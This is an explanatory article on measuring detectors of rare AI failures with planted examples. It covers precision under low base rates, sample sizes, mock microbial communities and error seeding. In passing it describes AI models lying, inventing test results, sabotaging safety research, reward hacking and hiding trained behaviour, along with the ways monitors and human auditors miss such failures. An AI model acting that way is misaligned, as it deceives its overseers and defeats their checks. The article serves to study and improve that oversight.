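# Testing detectors of rare AI failures with planted examples

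## Why rare failures are planted, and how a detector is scored

Testing with planted examples measures how well a detector finds rare failures. The tester adds known failures to ordinary material from an AI system, runs the detector on everything, and counts how many of the planted failures it flags.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Occasionally, a model contradicts its own information, reports a test result it invented, or leaves a fault in code it was supposed to repair. Developers want to detect these failures, but testing a detector requires examples, and a failure that occurs once in ten thousand outputs is hard to collect by the hundred. Researchers therefore make their own. A *planted item* is an example of a failure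 that someone deliberately put into a test, so its identity and position are known. A *natural failure* is one that arose in ordinary use, without anyone asking for it or training the model to produce it. The problem is that testers measure the detector on planted items but want to know how well it will detect natural failures.

### What a detector reads

A detector is anything that scores an item for a particular failure. It may be a trained classifier, a second language model instructed to act as a judge, or a human reviewer.

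The item may be a single piece of output text, such as an answer, which the detector can compare with a source document. It may be the transcript of an agent, a model that runs commands, opens files and uses other tools. The transcript records each step and what came back, and it can be far too long for a person to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites test runs of 100 million to a billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per task. The item may even be an entire model, in which case the detector is an investigation and the result is a verdict on what behaviour, if any, the model's makers trained it to hide.

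A detector can instead examine the model's internal computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, and the next layer computes its own lists from these. These intermediate results are called the model's *activations*. Nobody decided in advance what each number should represent, but a simple formula can often recover information about the text from them.

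An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the products:

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_d·a_d

The a's are the activations and the θ's are the weights. Training the probe means finding weights that give high scores to known failures and low scores to known clean items. A response has one list of activations per token, so most probes combine the lists into one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tried using the average, the maximum, the last token alone and a weighted sum.

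Another option is to read a single position. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, which gives the model's state just before it answers. The activations at that token were a list of 8,192 numbers, and the researchers had 100 labelled examples. With that many weights to adjust, a probe fits 100 examples perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal, so only its score on examples held out of training can show whether they do.

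Probing began as a diagnostic tool for finding where a model holds particular information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and describes its later conversion into a safety monitor. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that they reuse activations the model computes anyway, and that some developers now run them in production to watch for misuse. In *Mycelium*, a survey of detectors for false or unsupported statements, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare detectors that read only text with those that read internal states. Text-only detectors work on any model, including those whose makers keep the internals closed. Detectors that read internal states may pick up failures that the text does not show, but they need access to the model and often work for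 only one version of it.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

What comes out of most detectors is a score, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which it counts as a flag. Every item then lands in one of four groups. A failure that the detector flags is a true positive (TP) and one that it passes is a false negative (FN), or miss. A clean item that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

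- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real failures that the detector flags (other names are true positive rate and sensitivity)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean items that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are real failures
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (all items), where the items are those the detector will see in use
- balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

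A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy, the share of all items the detector gets right, is nearly useless for rare failures. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, a detector that never flags anything has a plain accuracy of 99.99%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

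Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is run on a million outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is a failure, and then on a test set of 100 failures and 100 clean items.

| | A million outputs in use | Test set of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Clean items | 999,900 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
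| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 98.9% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Each failure has one clean item for company in the test and 9,999 in use, and the false alarms grow with the clean items. With p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

A detector with a precision of 0.9% may still be useful as a first filter. A reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs has about 10,000 to read instead of a million, and about one in 112 of them is a real failure, compared with one in 10,000 of all outputs. But this precision is far too low to justify stopping an agent automatically.

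The formula is in textbooks, but people still overlook it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports an example from finance. A detector scanned the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves, which it treated as signs of an economic announcement, and its detections were checked against official calendars of announcements. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, where the base rate was 100%, none of its detections was false. On the first Fridays of the month, where the base rate was 82%, 9.0% were false. On business days 6 to 16, when only about a tenth of days had an announcement of the relevant kind, 81.7% were false. Anyone who had used the average precision on the first two sets of dates to predict precision on the third would have expected 95.5%, but it was 18.3%.

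The formula's prediction of 17.7% is impressive, but Huang and colleagues gave it the recall measured on each set of dates. By their counts, recall was 90% for the Federal Reserve dates and only about two thirds for the others. If they had used 90% throughout, the formula would have predicted about 23%. That is still far better than 95.5%, but the difference in recall shows that it can change with the material. The Federal Reserve dates also included no clean items, so a test on them alone could not have measured the false positive rate.

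The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI failures. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models as checkers of bibliographies, where the failure is a fabricated reference. At a base rate of 2%, one of the models, GPT-5.1, had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false. By the formula, this means it was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a sound one. The arithmetic also applies to human reviewers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If one assignment in a hundred were sabotaged and the auditors flagged each kind at the same rate as before, 1.6% of their flags would be right.

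A lower false positive rate keeps precision up when failures are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% when 0.1% are. In the second case, cutting wrongful interference to 0.1% of harmless interactions brings precision back to 47.4%. When a failure is ten times rarer, the false positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Higher recall can't make up the difference, because recall can't exceed 100%. Some benchmarks therefore report precision at a stated base rate alongside the raw scores, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does for monitors that try to predict unethical conduct.

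### AUROC

All of these measures depend on the threshold. Researchers who want to compare detectors before anyone has chosen one usually report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area beneath it has a plainer meaning, which *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives:

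AUROC = P(a random failure scores higher than a random clean item)

with ties counting as half. Suppose three failures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean items score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs. The failure has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If one clean item in 10,000 scores above every failure and the rest score below every failure, the AUROC is 0.9999. Yet in the stream of a million outputs, any threshold low enough to catch a failure also produces about 100 false alarms, and at least half the flags are wrong. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical and other image analysis, gives a less extreme example, with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision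 of 0.32. Average precision summarises precision across thresholds, and it does change with the base rate.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) defends the AUROC against critics who would drop it for rare events. It argues that the AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the proportion of failures, and that anyone who cares about recall should measure recall. That seems right, and many papers now report both. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, test their probes on sets of half failures and half clean items, and report the AUROC and the recall at a 1% false positive rate. Even 1% is high if only 1 in 10,000 items is a failure.

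A threshold chosen for one version of a model can also become unreliable when developers update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates shifted the false positive rate of probes at a fixed threshold but hardly changed the AUROC, so checking the AUROC missed most of these shifts.

### Why researchers plant

Suppose a team wants 100 natural failures for its test, and failures occur in 1 in 10,000 outputs. On average, it must label a million outputs, which at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of one person's working time. *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with estimating the probability of rare events, uses the same rule of thumb for the number of samples needed in direct sampling, 100 divided by the probability of the event.

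Running the detector first and labeling only the outputs it flags gives a good estimate of precision but cannot give recall. In the worked example, this means reading 10,089 outputs. Recall also depends on how many failures the detector missed, and the ten it missed are among the 989,911 outputs it passed, about one in 99,000.

Mohl and colleagues tested AI scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks, such as an answer left where the model can read it. As a compromise, they had people check a sample of flagged transcripts and a sample of unflagged ones from each benchmark, then weighted the results to match the full set. They wanted about 100 verified failures for a usable estimate of recall. With random sampling, they would have had to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many at a base rate of 10%, which is a thousand times higher than the rate in the worked example. Even with the compromise,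 they struggled to reach 100. Natural transcripts had also supplied few clear failures for developing the scanners, so they planted some for that purpose and excluded them from the reported scores. Not every benchmark excludes planted failures from its scores.

Planting failures removes the need to search for them and settles details that human labellers would otherwise have to argue over. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test set for hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present confidently. The researchers write that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. When researchers insert an error themselves, they know which words are wrong and what the right ones were.

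A shortage of real examples makes detectors harder to train as well as to test, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that manufactured examples help with training only up to a point. They started with one to ten real spam emails and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of examples this way helped a probe about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probe worse, apparently because it had begun to learn the language model's writing style.

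### How many items a test needs

Recall measured on n planted items is a proportion, and it has the sampling error of any proportion. The standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n). For a detector that catches 90% of the planted items:

| Planted items | Caught | Standard error | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 6.7 points | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 3.0 points | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

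The intervals are Wilson intervals. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give an upper limit of 103% for the test with 20 items. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) avoids that formula for a similar reason, in a study where some sets had as few as 80 errors.

Only failures count towards the estimate of recall, so the rarer they are, the more texts a tester has to label. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) calculates that estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence, takes 99 failures. That means labelling 396 texts if a quarter of them are failures, but 990,000 if 1 in 10,000 is. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, so a thousand planted errors made from ten templates give a much less precise estimate than it suggests. Planting more errors also doesn't reduce the uncertainty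 about how well the detector catches natural ones.

The false positive rate needs clean items, and for rare failures it needs a great many. Say the detector raises no false alarm on n of them. If its true false positive rate is F, the probability of such a clean sheet is (1 − F)ⁿ. The largest F still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this probability down to 0.05:

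(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest. The approximation is called the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it has been in the medical literature since 1975 and is still used to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that nobody has yet observed.

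So a perfect record on 100 clean items shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 3%, which allows up to 30,000 false alarms in a million outputs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean items with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. A tester needs a bound about this low because, in the worked example, even a precision of 50% requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%. The human auditors of sabotage accused none of the 49 honest assignments with at least 90% confidence. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* rightly does not conclude that their false positive rate is zero, since the rule allows a rate of up to about 6%.

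The same reasoning can bound the failure rate itself, if it accounts for failures that the grader or scanner misses. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more when no failure has been found, Mohl and colleagues ask for about 75 transcripts if human graders catch 80% of failures, and about 120 if a scanner catches half. Both numbers come from 3/(0.05 × recall), where recall is the share of failures caught.

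Collecting 30,000 ordinary outputs is easy, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of them will be natural failures. Somebody therefore has to check each flagged output before counting the flag as false.

### Four ways of planting

The most direct way to plant a failure is to edit an existing output. Qiu and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and had language models change chosen words to attribute a fact to the wrong person, shift a date, or add an invented detail. The unedited passage serves as the matching clean item.

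Researchers can also prompt a model to misbehave by telling it to lie or to do a task badly on purpose. The model then produces the whole output itself, but the misbehaviour is instructed. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this method for part of a dataset of agent transcripts.

Researchers train the behaviour into the model so that it appears without instructions. The result is a *model organism*, a model deliberately given a known flaw so that others can test detection methods on it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them.

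The remaining way is to mix in labelled items from another source. *RH-Detect* (2026) does this for reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without achieving the task's purpose. It draws on several existing collections, including transcripts of agents at work and pairs of hacking and honest answers to the same task. A test set with known items in known proportions is called a *known-composition benchmark*. Its items may well be natural failures found elsewhere, in which case only their placement in the test is artificial.

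Real projects don't always fit neatly into these categories. Belikova and Rykov describe "semi-natural" tests, in which researchers withhold a document that the model needs, or pick questions it is likely to get wrong, and then wait for it to make an error. The researchers don't write the error or ask for it, but they deliberately make it more likely.

### Five ways in which a planted item can differ

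Planted items may be easier to see than natural failures. *Obviousness* is how much evidence of failure an item shows on its face. For example, a date wrong by two centuries is more obvious than one wrong by a year. Qiu and colleagues grade their insertions as obvious, moderate or subtle, so readers can see how recall depends on the grade. Natural failures have no such grades, and people are least likely to have found the subtle ones.

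An item's *origin* is the process that produced it. An editing model has its own style, and an instruction to lie may leave traces of itself in the activations. A detector can score well by picking up that style or those traces, which natural failures lack.

A failure's surroundings can also affect how easy it is to detect. These include the rest of the transcript, the kind of task, and the clean items around the failure. An error that stands out in a polished encyclopedia article may not stand out in a rambling log.

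*Label certainty* is how sure anyone can be that the item is a failure of the intended kind. This should be planting's greatest strength, and it is for a swapped date, but much less so for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model may say something false because it is playing a role, because of a trained reflex, or because a prompt changed what it takes to be true. It is unclear in all of these cases whether the model is trying to mislead anyone, so an item planted as a lie may not be one.

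Finally, *frequency* is how often the failure occurs among the items, commonly half the time in a test and hardly ever in use. The precision formula corrects for this difference as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With human reviewers they may not, since someone who expects half the items to be sabotage may read differently from someone who has seen nothing wrong for a month. The other four differences affect recall and the false positive rate directly, and no formula corrects for them. Their combined effect is the *planted-natural gap*, the difference between a detector's performance on planted items and its performance on natural failures of the same kind. Measuring this gap requires some natural failures.

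## Mixtures of known composition: microbial samples and chat logs

Microbiologists had to find rare items in large mixtures long before AI developers did. A sample of soil or stool contains many species of bacteria, some making up far less than 1% of the total, and nobody knows its exact composition. Laboratories therefore test their methods on a *mock community*, a mixture of known species in known amounts. They process it as they would a real sample and compare the result with the known composition. Mock communities are the clearest example of a known-composition benchmark, and microbiologists have already run into many of the problems that can arise when testing with planted AI failures.

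### Mock communities

To find out which bacteria a sample contains, a laboratory breaks the cells open, extracts the DNA and makes many copies of part of one gene, usually the 16S gene, which all bacteria have in slightly different versions. A machine reads the copies, and software assigns each read to a species. Each species' share of the reads is used to estimate its share of the sample. Every step favours some species over others. For example, cells with tough walls release less DNA, and the primers (short strands of DNA that start the copying) fit some species' genes better than others. *The Madness of Microbiome* (Pollock, Glendinning and colleagues, 2018) strongly encourages researchers to include a mock community, which is a mixture of known species in known proportions. It notes that a mixture of whole cells tests the entire process, while a mixture of already extracted DNA doesn't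 test the extraction.

*Culture-Independent Metagenomic Surveillance of Commercially Available Probiotics with High-Throughput Next-Generation Sequencing* tested a mixture of DNA and a mixture of live cultures, each made from seven kinds of *Lactobacillus*. In the DNA mixture, the common species got about the right share of reads: the one at 45% got 41.6%, and the one at 35% got 35.5%. But a group that made up 3% of the mixture got no reads. In the live mixture, the species at 45% got 65.1% of the reads, the one at 35% got only 15.8%, and two species, at 3% and 1%, got none. The group missing from the DNA results got 4.1% this time, so rarity alone does not explain which species went missing.

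The calculated composition of a mixture can also be wrong. The Human Microbiome Project, a large survey of the bacteria of healthy adults, prepared a mock community of 21 species. *Evaluation of 16S rDNA-Based Community Profiling for Human Microbiome Research* (2012) reports that the results differed so much from the calculated amounts that the researchers stopped trusting the calculation. They measured the mixture again with a method that doesn't rely on primers and used that measurement as the reference.

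### Reading off a limit of detection

An *even* mixture contains its species in equal amounts, so it easily shows which ones the method favours. A *staggered* mixture contains them in very different amounts and shows how rare a species can be before the method misses it. *Ultra-deep, long-read nanopore sequencing of mock microbial community standards* describes two commercial standards made from the same ten species. In the even one, eight bacteria make up 12% each and two yeasts 2% each. In the staggered one, one bacterium makes up 89.1%, and the rest fall by factors of ten to 0.000089%, or roughly one part in a million.

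Schols, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Schistosome species, parasite development, and co-infection combinations determine microbiome dynamics*, used the DNA version of the logarithmic standard in a study of freshwater snails. The yeasts have no 16S gene, which leaves eight species to find:

| Species | Share of the DNA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Listeria monocytogenes* | 89.1% | found |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 8.9% | found |
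| *Bacillus subtilis* | 0.89% | found |
| *Escherichia coli* | 0.089% | found, 4 reads |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 0.089% | found, 7 reads |
| *Lactobacillus fermentum* | 0.0089% | missed |
| *Enterococcus faecalis* | 0.00089% | missed |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 0.000089% | missed |

The *limit of detection* is the lowest amount that the method still finds, here 0.089%. For the snails, Schols and colleagues ignored any sequence variant with fewer than four reads in a sample because they considered it below the limit and probably an error. This removed 2,546 of the original 5,923 variants, which is a large share given that the rule was based on four reads in one mixture.

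The limit also depends on how many reads the laboratory collects. Judging by the reads for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, *L. fermentum* should have produced about one read, and a species that averages one read will produce none 37% of the time. *Comparison of DNA Extraction Methods for Microbial Community Profiling* calculates how many reads it takes to see a species of abundance p at least once with 95% confidence. The number is about 3/p, by the rule of three. *L. fermentum* accounts for 0.012% of the 16S genes in the standard, so detecting it would take about 25,000 reads. Detecting *S. aureus* would take about three million.

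More reads don't always help, though. Jones and Bagby (2026), in *NAP*, tested their software on simulated samples in which one species dominated and seven others became steadily rarer. Each abundance level had three samples, which gave the software 21 chances to find a rare species. It found all 21 at an abundance of 1%, 18 at 0.5%, 17 at 0.2% and 11 at 0.1%. About 100,000 reads per sample passed quality control, so a species at 0.1% should still have had about 100 reads, yet the software missed 10 of the 21 at that level.

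When Jones and Bagby simulated 20 species at 5% each, the software found every genus (a group of closely related species). When they spread 20 species between 0.1% and 40%, recall fell to 92%, a drop that a test using only the even mixture would have hidden. The software also missed an abundant species. In all three replicates of a commercial mixture that imitates the gut, it failed to detect a species with an expected share of 14%, because it assigned the reads to two close relatives that weren't in the mixture.

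### Spike-ins

Researchers can process a mock community alongside real samples to check that a particular batch worked. *Taxon Disappearance from Microbiome Analysis Reinforces the Value of Mock Communities* (Yeh, Needham and colleagues, 2018) describes a sequencing run in which one group of marine microbes almost vanished. The group should have made up about 9% of the even mixture and 1.8% of the staggered mixture, but it measured 0.15% and zero. It reappeared when the researchers sequenced the same material again, and they never found the cause. Apart from the missing group, the seawater samples from the bad run had not looked unusual. Only about one run in fifty was this bad, but without the mock communities the researchers might have published the faulty data.

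A *spike-in* is a known item that the tester adds to every real sample, so that it goes through the process alongside the sample's own contents. It can reveal a problem confined to one sample, which a mock community in its own tube can't. Soil and faeces, for example, contain substances that interfere with extracting and copying DNA, in amounts that vary between samples. Galla, Praeg and colleagues (2023), in *Mock community as an in situ positive control for amplicon sequencing*, added two species of bacteria to samples of cow dung before extracting the DNA. The spike-in exposed two outliers. One appeared to have 9.84 times fewer gene copies than expected, and the other 3.78 times more.

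A spike-in also gives an estimate of the total amount of bacteria, which can't be worked out from shares alone. If a known number of added gene copies accounts for 1% of the reads, the sample itself contained about 99 times that number. This assumes that the process treats the added bacteria like the others, but it treated even the two added species differently. The ratio between them should have been 0.43 and was 1.28, but it was about the same in dung as in tubes that contained only the spike-in, so the bias was stable. Once the spike-in took up more than 10% of the reads, it distorted the measured diversity of the sample.

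The added bacteria have to be foreign to the sample, or nobody could tell them from the bacteria already in it. People testing detectors of AI failures don't have this constraint, because they can record which transcript they planted and where. They can make a planted failure resemble a natural one as closely as they can manage.

### Commutability

Good results on a correctly prepared mixture do not guarantee that a method works on real samples. In the Human Microbiome Project's tests, software could assign more than 95% of the reads from the mock community to a genus, but only about 80% of the reads from stool. Most of the unassigned stool reads belonged to two bacterial families, and many were probably from real organisms with no close relative in the reference collection. The mock community was easier to classify because it consisted of well-studied organisms with fully sequenced genomes.

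Laboratory medicine calls the missing property *commutability*. A reference material is commutable if measuring methods respond to it as they respond to real samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, define this formally for two methods. The relation between the methods' results on the reference material must closely match the relation between their results on real samples. A material can therefore be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another.

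The definition also applies to detectors of AI failures. Suppose a judge that reads text and a probe that reads activations each catch 80% of planted lies, but the judge catches 70% of natural lies and the probe 40%. The planted lies are not commutable for that pair, and anyone who used them to choose between the two would see a tie. The same lies might still give the correct ranking of two text judges. Commutability doesn't require a small gap between planted and natural catch rates. If both detectors' catch rates were 20 percentage points lower on natural lies, the gap would be large but the comparison between them would still hold.

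Blood tests that look for small amounts of tumour DNA show what can happen when a material is not commutable. Many of the controls are artificial, made from DNA that a laboratory has broken up mechanically or from small rings of DNA called plasmids. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, a review, reports that such controls may work well in the later steps of the test but fail to show how much natural DNA is lost during extraction. They can distort the estimated limit of detection and lead to over-optimistic claims. None of the commercial materials in the comparisons the review cites matched natural DNA on every measure.

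Natural samples have realistic complexity, but they are an incomplete reference because nobody knows their true composition, and spike-ins supply only part of it. For this reason, *Variability and bias in microbiome metagenomic sequencing*, a comparison between laboratories, used both natural samples and mixtures of known composition.

### Clio and synthetic conversations

The closest AI counterpart of a mock community is a collection of synthetic conversations on known topics. Anthropic used one to test Clio, a tool for learning what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. Clio has a language model summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool recovered the known topics of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

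That is a good result for common topics but little evidence about rare ones. The 5% rate for guessing is what you would expect from about twenty equally common topics with nearly 1,000 conversations each. If there had been another topic with 20 conversations and Clio had lost all of them, its accuracy would have dropped by about 0.1 percentage points. To protect privacy, Clio in real use also discards groups with too few users or conversations, so it will miss a sufficiently rare topic by design. Overall accuracy on an even mixture cannot reveal these misses, but recall for each topic on a staggered mixture could.

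Anthropic also planted items to test the part of Clio that checks group descriptions for private information. The researchers took descriptions from a real run and subtly edited some to include fictional private details. The test set had 630 edited descriptions and 607 clean ones, and the checker classified 98% of them correctly, making about 25 mistakes. The planted details appeared in otherwise real descriptions, so their context was natural. But about half of the test set contained private details, an unnaturally high share, so the checker's precision could be far lower in use.

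Newer tools search agent transcripts for misbehaviour that nobody defined in advance. *Hodoscope* (2026) ranks an agent's actions so a person can review the most suspicious or unusual ones first. The researchers tested it on three datasets with known bad actions and measured how much text a reviewer would read before reaching the first one. The reviewer would read between 0.007% and 0.151% of the text with Hodoscope, compared with 0.344% to 0.725% when picking actions at random. A rival clustering method beat random picking on two of the datasets, but on the third the reviewer would have to read 2.381% of the text, more than three times as much as with random picking.

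Finding one bad action quickly is useful, but it doesn't measure recall. Of the first 20 actions that Hodoscope ranked, between one and six were bad on average, depending on the dataset. The researchers did not report the count for longer lists because the tool is designed to show a few examples of one kind of behaviour and then move on to others. This design suits discovery, but measuring how often a failure occurs requires a different tool once Hodoscope has found it.

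*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) measures the share of failure types on a human-made list that an automated analysis also finds, which is a kind of recall. Its tool, AutoTraceGT, works through transcripts in rounds, revising its categories as it goes. On all three datasets, it had higher recall than the same model did when it read as many transcripts at once as its input could hold. A language model decided which categories matched. To check its decisions, the researchers had two graduate students judge 100 of the pairs. The students agreed with each other on 87% of them, and about as well with the model.

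### The same failures at three dilutions

None of these scores shows what happens to a detector as failures become rarer and everything else stays the same. A tester can find out by mixing the same planted items into larger and larger amounts of clean material. Take 50 planted failures and a detector that scores items one at a time, with a fixed threshold, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%:

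| Planted share | Items in total | Planted failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 40 | 999 | 4% |

The detector gives each failure the same score whatever else is in the pile, so it catches the same 40 every time and only the number of false alarms grows. Similarly, when a laboratory dilutes a mock community, the amount of stray bacteria in its chemicals stays constant, so they make up a larger share of the sample. In *Microbiota data from low biomass milk samples is markedly affected by laboratory*, more than 96% of the reads came from the planted bacteria at the two higher concentrations. At the lowest, 60% did, and a single contaminant accounted for 37%.

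If the detector's recall at a fixed threshold changes between dilutions, something is wrong with the test. Perhaps the larger pile has longer transcripts, or the tester has changed the threshold. It helps to build each pile by adding clean items to the previous one, all from the same source.

Recall may still fall for the system as a whole. Suppose a reviewer has time to read only 100 flagged items and picks them at random. At 1 in 10, the detector flags 49 items, and the reviewer sees all 40 failures among them. At 1 in 100 the reviewer sees about 29 of the 40, and at 1 in 1,000 about four. Reading the highest scores first would help only if the failures outscore most of the false alarms.

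A method that reads the collection as a whole can lose recall even without any such limit on reviewing. A model that reads 200 random transcripts at once is almost certain to see at least one planted failure if 1 in 10 transcripts contains one. The chance falls to about 87% at 1 in 100 and 18% at 1 in 1,000. Clustering has a related weakness, because 50 similar failures can easily form their own group among 500 items, but among 50,000 they may end up inside a larger group of ordinary items that resemble them. For methods like these, no formula can convert a score at one dilution into a score at another, so testers have to run the test again at the lower rate.

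### Rare failures and human reviewers

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task loosely like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At those rates, a reviewer would find 42 of 50 planted items if they made up 1 in 10 of the items reviewed, and 35 if they made up 1 in 100.

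A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that the volunteers had become more reluctant to say yes but were no worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart. In effect, people raise their threshold when they expect to find nothing, which lowers recall but also reduces false alarms. Several attempts to correct this failed. The researchers succeeded by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and the volunteers learned whether each answer was right.

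Pictures of tools are very different from an agent's transcript, and the volunteers had no professional stake in the result. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) addressed the second objection in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

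This affects how to read the auditing experiment described earlier, in which more than half of the assignments contained sabotage. If auditors of AI research behave like radiologists, they would catch a smaller share of sabotage in a workplace where it almost never happened, and they would also accuse fewer honest researchers. The experiment then overstates their recall, and its estimate of their precision when sabotage is rare may be too low. Testing this requires planting a few cases of sabotage among a lot of ordinary work, which is slow. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to place their 100 cases.

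## Inserted bugs and real bugs in code

Programmers were planting failures long before AI developers were. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in a program to keep its testers alert. He borrowed the idea from air-defence radar, where operators watched a screen for hours for something that almost never appeared. The system showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them attentive and made it possible to measure how many they noticed. Two years later, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contained. He usually gets the credit for this method, which testers call *error seeding*.

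Code is a good place to compare planted and natural failures, because researchers can usually run a program to check whether it is faulty.

### Error seeding

A tester plants S bugs in a program without telling the test team where they are. The team finds s of them, along with n real bugs. Its recall on planted bugs is s/S. If it finds real bugs at the same rate, then n is that same share of all the real bugs, so

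real bugs ≈ n ÷ (s/S) = n × S / s

Suppose the team finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 12 real ones. The estimated total is 12 × 100 / 80 = 15 real bugs, which leaves three still to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch has a mark.

The estimate depends on the planted faults being representative of the actual ones, a condition Cameron (2013) states in the lecture notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. If the team catches 80% of planted bugs but only 40% of real ones, the 12 real bugs it found are 40% of 30, and 18 are still in the program. The tester has the same three numbers whether or not the planted bugs are representative, and can't tell from those numbers whether they are.

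The size of the error is easy to work out. On average, the team finds the true total times its recall on real bugs, and the formula divides this by its recall on planted bugs:

estimate ≈ true total × (recall on real bugs / recall on planted bugs)

Here the ratio is 0.4/0.8, so the estimate is half the true number, however many bugs the tester plants. The difference in recall makes the estimate of 15 too low by 15, whereas chance would typically put it off by about two if both kinds of bug were equally easy to find.

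*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a direct test of this assumption. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs written by different people for the same job and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. Both planted and real errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. This is fairly weak support, because the formula depends on the average difficulty of each kind, and two groups can cover the same range but have different averages. The researchers also found that a planted error occasionally corrected a real one, which changes the number of real errors that the method is supposed to estimate.

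### Mutants and real faults

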